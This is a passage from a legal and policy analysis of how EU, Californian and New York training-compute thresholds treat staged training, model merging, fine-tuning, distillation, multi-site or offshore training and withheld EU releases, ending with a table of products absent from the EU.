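If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in four successive runs, each continuing from the previous run's parameters, the total counted under EU rules would still have been 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model, even if a contractor does the work. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must therefore track its compute and notify the Commission if later training will take the total past the threshold.

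If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with another 3 × 10^24, the full 1.2 × 10^25 probably counts under the AI Act. The provider could argue that only the first amount counts, because the Act's preamble refers to compute used "prior to deployment". This argument is weak, because the improved version has its own deployment and all of the training came before it.

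Treating every version as one model can also help a provider. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats versions descended from the same pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. It accepts that the August 2027 deadline for older models may apply to a version released today. A developer that keeps improving an old model can therefore postpone its duties, although it can't reduce the compute counted toward the threshold.

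California's threshold also applies to the combined compute of a developer's successive stages of training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025; Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

Developers can also train several models separately and merge them, for instance by averaging their parameters. Merging takes almost no compute. The EU guidelines add up the compute used to train all the merged models, so a model merged from four that each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train would count as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 doesn't mention merging and refers to "the original training run" in the singular. A developer could argue that only one of the merged models counts, but the final parameters come from all of them, so a court would probably include them all.

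Neither law adds together the training compute of models that stay separate, even if one application sends each request to whichever model suits it best. The drawback of this approach is that each model learns only from its own training.

### Fine-tuning and model expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, studied whether developers could avoid the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order by training in stages. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, continued with another 4 × 10^25 on general data, and argued that neither stage exceeded the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several.

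They wanted to catch disguised retraining without covering ordinary fine-tuning, which is too common for a regulator to track. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the time. To find a dividing line, they calculated how much extra compute produces a measurable improvement. They put the random variation in a model's loss at about 1 per cent, so they required a fall of 2 per cent. In the scaling law they used, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of

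0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4 per cent. They rounded this up to 15.

SB 53 is stricter because it counts all of a developer's fine-tuning. This is safer because a small amount of post-training can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI guesses that the training that turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of pre-training compute. A 15 per cent rule would leave out both examples.

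They also examined model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. The studies they reviewed reported savings of 20 to 76 per cent compared with training the larger model from scratch. The European Commission's guidelines, published later, count the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer reuses. SB 53 probably counts it too, because expansion is a "material modification" of an earlier model.

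Counting both stages still gives a lower total than training from scratch would. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. But these thresholds would penalise one efficient training method and not others. The developer of an expanded model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have duties in the United States, while a developer who saved the same compute through better data, and whose model was equally capable, would not.

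### One run over several data centres

The location and ownership of the chips do not affect the count. Under the hardware-based method, an EU provider includes every chip it uses, with a weighted average speed if the types differ. SB 53's threshold also applies to the total computing power used to train the model. If a developer rents chips from four cloud companies and performs 3 × 10^25 operations with each, its total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and it is a frontier developer.

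The answer is less clear if several companies pool their own chips to train a model together. In the EU, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For a consortium, the European Commission expects the provider to be the coordinator in most cases, though it could be the consortium itself. Either way, all the compute used in the training run counts toward the threshold.

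In California, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. If five companies each contributed 3 × 10^25 operations to one model, the total of 1.5 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model, but each company could claim that it had used only its own share. The state could reply that the companies had acted as one, or that the company in charge had used all the chips. The law doesn't specify how to divide compute among partners.

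### Ball's argument about decentralised training

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, technology policy writer Dean Ball argued that training across many sites could make compute thresholds unworkable. Ball wrote that there may be many ways to divide 10^26 operations, and that a developer who did so could hide the full scale of a training run from the government. He was worried about less visible developers doing this, but not very worried about OpenAI or other leading companies.

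Training across sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates to billions of parameters, and distance slows these exchanges. Ball acknowledges that it might never work across different companies' data centres or different types of chip. But almost everyone in AI has a reason to improve it. Large companies want to combine their data centres and draw power from several places, universities and start-ups want to share their chips, and Chinese developers need to make the most of hardware limited by US export controls.

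Ball's main example is rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who train large models. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have required these checks only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The US Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule, which Ball expected to include a compute threshold. A customer could stay below such a threshold at every facility by dividing a training run into three or four parts.

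A good argument against thresholds for cloud companies is that a developer can divide a run among several of them, and each company sees only the work done on its own chips. If four companies each host 3 × 10^25 operations of the same run, none can tell from its own records that the total exceeds 10^26. Lowering the limit for each facility would help, but it would also require checks on many more ordinary customers.

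The argument doesn't hold for the AI Act or SB 53, whose thresholds apply to developers. A developer has to coordinate the whole run, so it knows how much compute the run uses. Dividing the work among data centres doesn't change the total that the developer must compare with the threshold. A developer that doesn't report a model above the EU threshold has broken the law.

Decentralised training could still make these laws harder to enforce. A regulator can check a developer's compute figure against the records of a cloud company that hosted the entire run, but if several companies hosted parts of it, the regulator has to identify them all and combine their records.

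### When another company modifies a model: the EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one, and neither do the 2026 amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects a modification to have that effect if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

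Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 1 × 10^24 would be too little and 2.5 × 10^25 would be enough. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including evaluation and risk reduction. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

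If the company modifying a model can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original took, and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with a legal threshold. The cutoff for the modification is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown |
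|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25, with systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.5 × 10^24, without systemic risk | 5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that adds 1 × 10^25 FLOP to the larger model is therefore below the threshold if it knows how much compute was used to train the original, and above it if it doesn't. This means a company can take on duties because the original developer kept that figure secret.

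According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the consultation draft set the line for everyone at a third of a fixed threshold, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That much compute costs roughly $2,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, so the draft would have covered a lot of routine fine-tuning. The Commission made the final rule relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

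The one-third threshold is high. Outside estimates put the compute for GPT-4's entire training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company could use nearly that much to modify the larger model above without becoming its provider. DeepSeek used only about a quarter as much compute for DeepSeek-R1's post-training as for its earlier training. Another company could therefore turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model with a similar proportion of compute and stay below the threshold. The European Commission says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

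However, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it greatly changed the model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to measure such changes directly, by comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models.

### Gaps in the one-third rule

The rule can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP without a provider who has to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company used only 31 per cent of the original compute, less than the one third that would make it a provider. The first company's own model is still below the threshold. This gap is narrow. With a single modification, it exists only if the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the total can't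 exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk.

A more serious uncertainty is whether one company's successive modifications are added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify this. If a company modifies the 6 × 10^25 model three times, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP each time, it exceeds the threshold for modifications only if the three are added together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act refers to cumulative compute and to the model's whole lifecycle. Adding the changes together also fits the purpose of the rule, since the final model is the same whether the company trains it in one round or three.

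Adding up the compute that unrelated companies use to modify a model is harder to justify. If three companies modified the model in turn, each using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the last would have used only a third of the additional compute. The guidelines don't cover this case either.

The guidelines also don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the line. Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible, unless the company that modified the model releases it under its own name or trademark. The original provider may not know about the modification, because the Act doesn't require the other company to report it. Orrick suggests addressing this in contracts, for example by requiring customers to report changes and allow audits.

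Contracts work less well for open models, which anyone can download. Extra conditions could also make a licence too restrictive to count as free and open-source, and the provider would then lose its exemption from some documentation duties. This matters only for models without systemic risk, because models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

A provider can't avoid these rules by hiring another firm to continue training its model, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as part of the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the provider may keep control of the parameters. The European Commission treats this control as an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider modified the model.

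### Modified models in California

SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer leave open whether a company that modifies another developer's model is responsible for the compute the original developer used.

The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It doesn't require the same company to have trained the earlier model. The definition of a frontier developer, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a person who has trained such a model or started to, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

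A cumulative reading attributes all the training compute to the second company, while a narrower reading counts only the compute that company used itself.

| Original training | Second company adds | Cumulative reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^23 | Both companies are frontier developers | Only the first company is |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Only the second company is | Neither company is |

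In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) writes that the law seems to require cumulative counting but finds problems with both approaches. For example, Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, cumulative counting might make it a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it used.

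Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 72B for customer service wouldn't make Airbnb a frontier developer on either reading, because training the model took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of California's threshold. Fine-tuning a later model trained with more than 10^26 operations could make Airbnb one.

Curl warns that if the law doesn't count training compute cumulatively, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open models and offer capabilities near the frontier with little oversight. Cursor makes a coding tool, Harvey serves lawyers, and Character.AI runs chatbots.

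The narrower reading fits the definition of a frontier developer better. If the law attributed all the earlier compute to anyone who modified a frontier model, the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing. The California Legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the developer definition refers to the technical rules for frontier models, which include the cumulative count. A court could also hesitate to accept a reading that leaves a model above 10^26 without a responsible developer, as in the second case.

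That case is the clearest example of how dividing training between companies could get around California's threshold. EU rules would still cover the original model if its developer released it in the EU, because 9 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the European threshold.

SB 1047 would have resolved part of the question. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, this is close to the EU's one-third cutoff. The bill wouldn't have resolved the second case, because the original model in that case was below the threshold.

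Curl suggests counting compute cumulatively but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The term would then cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, though officials would still have to decide what counts as substantial. Curl expects the Department of Technology to make the change, but the law only lets the department recommend new definitions to the legislature.

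### What the affiliates clause adds up

SB 53's revenue test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, which include the companies that control it, its subsidiaries and its sister companies. The affiliates clause does not combine their compute.

Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another subsidiary of the same parent continues training it with another 6 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but on the narrower reading neither subsidiary used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The affiliates clause doesn't change this, because it applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. The state would have to argue that the parent trained the model through its subsidiaries, or that the second subsidiary is responsible for the total.

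The EU wouldn't need an affiliates clause to cover a company that splits training equally between two subsidiaries. If the second subsidiary acts for the first, its work is part of the same model. If it acts independently, it becomes a provider itself, because it has used as much compute as the original training and the threshold is only a third of that amount.

The clause also leaves out the revenue of business partners and investors that don't control the developer. SB 53's definitions section doesn't define "control", so it is unclear how the clause applies to a joint venture with two equal owners.

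### Distillation

FIZ Karlsruhe, a German information institute, told the European Commission during the 2025 consultation that it was unclear how distillation counted. The institute gave the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that Meta developed to teach smaller ones.

The final guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total but count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens for the student takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, although the teacher's training compute was 20 times that threshold.

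A court might not accept the exclusion. The Act's preamble counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and a developer that trains a teacher only to improve its students has that intention. But one teacher can serve many students, and counting its full compute for each student would greatly overstate the compute used to produce them.

It is also unclear whether a student is always a separate model. The guidelines mention distillation as a technique that can blur where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. The Commission could therefore argue that a small version of a company's flagship model shares the flagship's duties, regardless of how much compute its own training used. The provider could answer that the student had its own pre-training run. If the teacher belongs to another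 company, the Commission can't make this lifecycle argument, and the one-third rule doesn't apply either, because the student's developer hasn't modified the teacher.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A student model isn't normally a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training compute probably doesn't count towards the student's total. Curl warns that a developer could bypass the law by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities. But if the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, its developer is already a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must have a safety framework and assess the risks of using the teacher internally. The developer would still avoid having to publish a transparency report on the student. A company that distils someone else's model may have no duties under SB 53.

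New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost at least $5 million to build. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* criticises New York for extending its law to smaller models this way. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the Act would have covered some distilled models below even the EU threshold. The rule never took effect because the text that replaced the bill has no distillation clause.

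Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies for distillation and similar methods. They also consider kickstarting, in which the student model can surpass its teacher, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier work in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a kickstarted model needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. In studies of reincarnation, matching an earlier model took 10 to 15 times less compute, and surpassing it took 2 to 5 times less.

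Their first remedy is to regulate the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would cover the student in the example above. It would also cover very small models that can do little of what their teachers can. New York's $5 million minimum would have excluded those models.

The other remedy is to lower the threshold tenfold for any model made by these methods, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This change could cover a student even if its teacher was below the normal threshold. But tenfold is near the upper end of the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report for matching a teacher. In another distillation study they cite, the student needed 60 per cent less compute, a factor of only 2.5. A tenfold reduction would therefore cover many models that couldn't match one trained from scratch at the normal threshold.

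Both remedies also require a regulator to know how the developer trained the student. The first requires the regulator to know the teacher's compute as well, and the student's developer may not have that figure if the teacher belongs to another company.

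## Moving training abroad or withholding a release

Moving a training run to another country does not change a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act, because the Act applies to whoever places the model on the EU market. Withholding the model from that market removes most of those duties. The American state laws depend mainly on who trained the model, so a Californian company remains subject to California's law if it doesn't release the model in Europe, and probably also if it trains the model in Texas or Norway.

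### Who comes under the AI Act

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. The location of the provider's chips makes no difference. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended other parts of the article but not this rule, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 2* shows.

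Training a model inside the EU doesn't trigger the Act's model rules, because the Act excludes work done before a model reaches the market. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in Finland, sell it only in the United States and Japan, and have none of the EU's duties for model providers. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer couldn't rely on it to test an unreleased model on thousands of European customers.

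The Act applies more widely to AI systems, such as a finished recruitment tool, than to the models inside them. It covers a foreign provider of a system if people use the system's output in the EU. The law firm Freshfields explains that the test for models is whether the provider places them on the EU market. Suppose an American consultancy runs another company's model in Ohio and emails the results to clients in Spain. The consultancy may have duties for its system, but the output rule does not impose any on the model's developer.

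A developer that withheld its model from European customers but used it internally could still be subject to the EU duties, because the European Commission's rule on internal use covers processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. The duties could apply, for example, if the developer used the model to screen job applicants in Dublin.

Freshfields also points out that the Act's importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, not to models. The importer of an ordinary foreign product has to check that the manufacturer followed EU law. Nobody has to do this for a model that Europeans use over the internet, so the Commission needs another point of contact.

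### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there in writing before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, including those for systemic risk. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the release and gives the AI Office information on request. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider.

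A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. A provider that skipped its risk assessment would therefore need a representative willing to overlook this. But the provider chooses its own representative, and Article 54 itself sets no penalty for one that keeps quiet.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the duty to appoint a representative unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that releases an open-source model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore needs a representative, but normally wouldn't need one for a model trained with a tenth of that compute. A French developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would keep its existing EU duties and would also have to appoint a representative.

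The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, sells representation to model providers, so it has seen the process first-hand but also gains from the duty to appoint a representative.

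### Models whose maker excludes the EU

A model that its developer sells only outside the EU may still enter the EU market as part of another company's product. Suppose an American developer licenses a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a Canadian company, which builds it into accounting software that it sells in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is on the EU market as soon as the software is. The American developer is the model's provider and has the duties for systemic risk, even if it has never had a European customer.

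The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the EU. If the Canadian company builds it into such a system anyway, the company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to evaluate and secure a model it didn't train, probably without access to the parameters, and it might not know how much compute was used in training. Most software companies would presumably choose another model or stay out of the EU.

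This sensibly ensures that someone is responsible for every model in use in the EU. It also makes staying out easy for the developer, who may need little more than a contract term. The guidelines leave open whether a line in the terms of use is enough or whether the developer must also block European accounts. A developer that banned European use in its terms but knowingly billed customers in Germany would struggle to argue that its exclusion was unequivocal.

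A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who downloads them, so keeping the model out of the EU is harder. The guidelines still appear to protect the developer if the licence clearly excludes the EU. Responsibility then passes to the company that brings the model into the EU as part of a product.

The Canadian company could reasonably object that the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or commissions it, that it did neither, and that the guidelines aren't binding. If the Court of Justice agreed, a model could enter the EU inside a product without anyone having the duties for the model, although the company would still have any duties that apply to its system.

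### Territory in the state laws

California's SB 53 has no clause on territory, and its definition of a frontier developer sets no condition on where the developer, the chips or the users are. Read literally, the law covers a frontier developer in Seoul that has never done business in California.

New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Any one of these connections is enough. A developer that trains in Texas and offers a chatbot nationwide has deployed its model partly in New York. To stay outside the law, it would have to turn away customers in the state and develop and operate the model elsewhere. The words "in part" set no minimum, so having a few engineers work on the model in a Manhattan office might be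 enough.

Illinois modelled its law in significant part on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster. Under either approach, the law would cover a developer that sells a frontier model to customers in Illinois, wherever it trained the model.

### Constitutional limits on the states

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

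The most relevant recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. California imports almost all its pork, so the ban mainly affected farmers in other states. The Court refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

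That helps the states, but the pork ban applied only to meat sold in California, and SB 53 has no such condition. California would find it much harder to justify demanding a safety framework from a Texan company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there. MultiState suggests that New York's clause could help the RAISE Act withstand this kind of challenge, and the comparison with pork supports that view, because a model deployed in New York resembles pork sold in California.

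A court could also limit SB 53 without deciding the constitutional question. California's courts presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct in other states unless the legislature made that intention clear. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court declined to apply California's unfair competition law to overtime that out-of-state employees had worked outside California. Oracle was a Californian company at the time, so the case gives some support to a Californian developer that trains elsewhere. But SB 53's duties mostly concern what a company does at its head office, such as writing a framework and reporting to the state, and have little to do with running the chips, which weakens the developer's argument.

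A successful challenge would probably do limited damage to SB 53. The law is severable, so if a court rejects one application of it, the rest remains in force. If the Texan company won, the law would still apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because all four have their headquarters in California.

### Federal preemption as of December 2026

Congress could remove the state duties altogether, since a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For incident reports, the state may let a developer follow a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

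The Trump administration has pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws but has not obtained it. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025 and then dropped it. In December 2025, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws are "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

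A June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so to override one the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation under an existing act, or a win in court. The privacy group EPIC goes further, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested each federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats litigation over Colorado's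 AI law as the test case. That law has no training-compute threshold, so a ruling on it might not resolve much about SB 53.

Panelists were still debating federal preemption of state AI regulation on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard may follow.

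Federal preemption of state laws would make withholding a model from the EU more attractive. A developer that keeps a model trained with more than 10^26 operations out of the EU still has duties under American state laws. If Congress suspended those duties without replacing them, the developer would have no duties for that model under either system.

### Three training sites and two release choices

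A hypothetical company based in California has more than $500 million in revenue and releases its models throughout the United States in 2027. It can train in the EU, in California or in a third country, and it can offer the model in the EU or not. The table shows the result for a model above both thresholds and for one between them, leaving out any law of the third country.

| Training site | 2 × 10^26, offered in the EU | 2 × 10^26, not offered in the EU | 5 × 10^25, offered in the EU | 5 × 10^25, not offered in the EU |
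|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU and state laws | State laws | EU law | Neither |
| California | EU and state laws | State laws | EU law | Neither |
| Third country | EU and state laws | State laws | EU law | Neither |

The three rows are identical, so this company gains nothing by moving its chips. Withholding a release from Europe changes the result for both models. It matters most for the smaller one, because the company then has no safety duties for it. If the company withholds the larger model, it avoids the EU's broader risk assessment, but California still requires it to have a safety framework and report incidents.

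The training site can matter for a developer with no other American connection. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has no customers or staff in the United States. If it rents chips in New York, it has arguably developed the model partly in that state, which would bring it under the RAISE Act. If it trains in Singapore, the RAISE Act doesn't apply, and California could hardly enforce SB 53 against it. A Californian company could do the same only by moving its whole business abroad and giving up its American customers, which would cost far more than compliance.

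If the Californian company withheld the larger model from everyone, it would also avoid having to publish the state's transparency report, but the duties on internal use would still apply.

### Rules that depend on chips and users

US export controls depend on where the chips are and who uses them, which the safety laws ignore. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster reported that month.

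Suppose a Chinese company and a French one each want to rent chips in Malaysia for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. The November rule may require a licence for the chips that serve the Chinese company, but it isn't aimed at the French one. If both companies release their models in the EU, they have the same duties for systemic risk, as they would if they had trained in Shanghai and Paris.

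The difference comes from the purpose of each kind of rule. Export controls are meant to stop certain companies from training powerful models, so officials have to track the hardware and its customers. The AI Act is meant to protect people in the EU from models on the market there, which pose the same risk wherever they were trained. An American developer that moved its training abroad to escape safety duties would still have them, and might also need an export licence for its chips.

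The US government can also control access to a finished model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A developer under such an order can't offer the model to the European public, so the EU's duties may never arise.

### The Brussels effect

A developer that withholds a release from the EU gives up a market of about 450 million people. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that this kind of pressure lets the EU set standards for the rest of the world. Companies that want to sell in Europe must follow its rules there, and it is often cheaper for them to follow the same rules everywhere. Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012.

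Bradford's argument depends on five conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't move away, which is usually true of consumers but often not of capital. Finally, making a separate version of the product for each market must cost more than applying the strictest rule to all of them.

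The AI Act meets most of these conditions. It is stricter than the American laws, and the AI Office has begun to enforce it. Its duties apply to models placed on the European market, wherever they were trained, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its data centre.

How hard it is for a developer to comply only in Europe depends on the duty. Protecting a model's parameters against theft protects them for customers everywhere, because they all use the same file. The results of a dangerous-capability test are equally valid in the United States and Europe. Training a second large model just for Europe would cost tens of millions of dollars. The security and testing duties should therefore affect how a developer treats a model worldwide, as long as it releases that model in the EU.

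The main objection is that developers don't have to release the same product everywhere. They can easily block users by country, switch off features or offer Europeans an older model. This is a strong objection to the Brussels effect in general, but it is weaker under the AI Act because a developer that releases a chatbot with fewer features is still placing the underlying model on the market. Its obligations under the model rules stay the same unless it changes the model. It could offer Europeans a smaller model distilled from the flagship, with total training compute below 10^25 FLOP, although the capability test might still apply.

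A developer can also release the model in the EU later. A delay postpones the duties that depend on the release, and if better models appear every few months, a six-month delay may mean that Europe skips a model. A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, but its duties continue until the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted. A provider that expects to win might therefore prefer to release elsewhere first. Waiting may not avoid every duty, because under the guidelines the obligations begin when the model meets the condition for systemic risk, which can happen before its release.

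The frontier laws give mixed evidence for the Brussels effect. CSIS found that American and international rules are converging on how to govern advanced AI. Europe wasn't the only source of the shared ideas, though. The state bills that became law mostly followed what companies already did, and the California Legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Three states also chose a compute threshold of 10^26 after the EU had chosen 10^25.

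European rules can still influence practice in the United States without changing American law. A developer that tests a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations for release in the EU will already have the results when it releases the model in the United States. American customers may benefit from any safeguards it adds, but no state law based on a compute threshold requires it to publish the results.

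## Whether developers have changed their conduct to avoid the thresholds

No well-known public case shows a developer splitting a training run, or moving it abroad, to stay below a compute threshold. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers don't do this. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU duties until August of that year. Most developers also keep their compute totals secret, and a company that stays just below a threshold has nothing to report. The closest public evidence is that some companies have withheld models from Europe and some Chinese companies train abroad. Privacy and competition law explain the withheld models better than the thresholds do, and chip supply is a better explanation for the training abroad.

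### Models withheld from Europe

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, not the AI Act. A month earlier, Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

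Meta then wrote the exclusion into its licence terms. The terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. They could still use products that other companies built with the models. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

Avoiding the 10^25 threshold doesn't explain which models Meta withheld from the EU. In the same month as its statement to Axios, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B there, although training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The models that Meta withheld were smaller. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

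Other well-known cases also point to other causes.

| Product | Absent from the EU | Reason given or reported | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May to July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Probably not |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Probably not |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | From September 2024 | Privacy law and unpredictable regulation | Probably not |
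| Tencent's Hunyuan-Large | From November 2024 | None in the licence | No |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 to February 2025 | None tied to compute | Probably |

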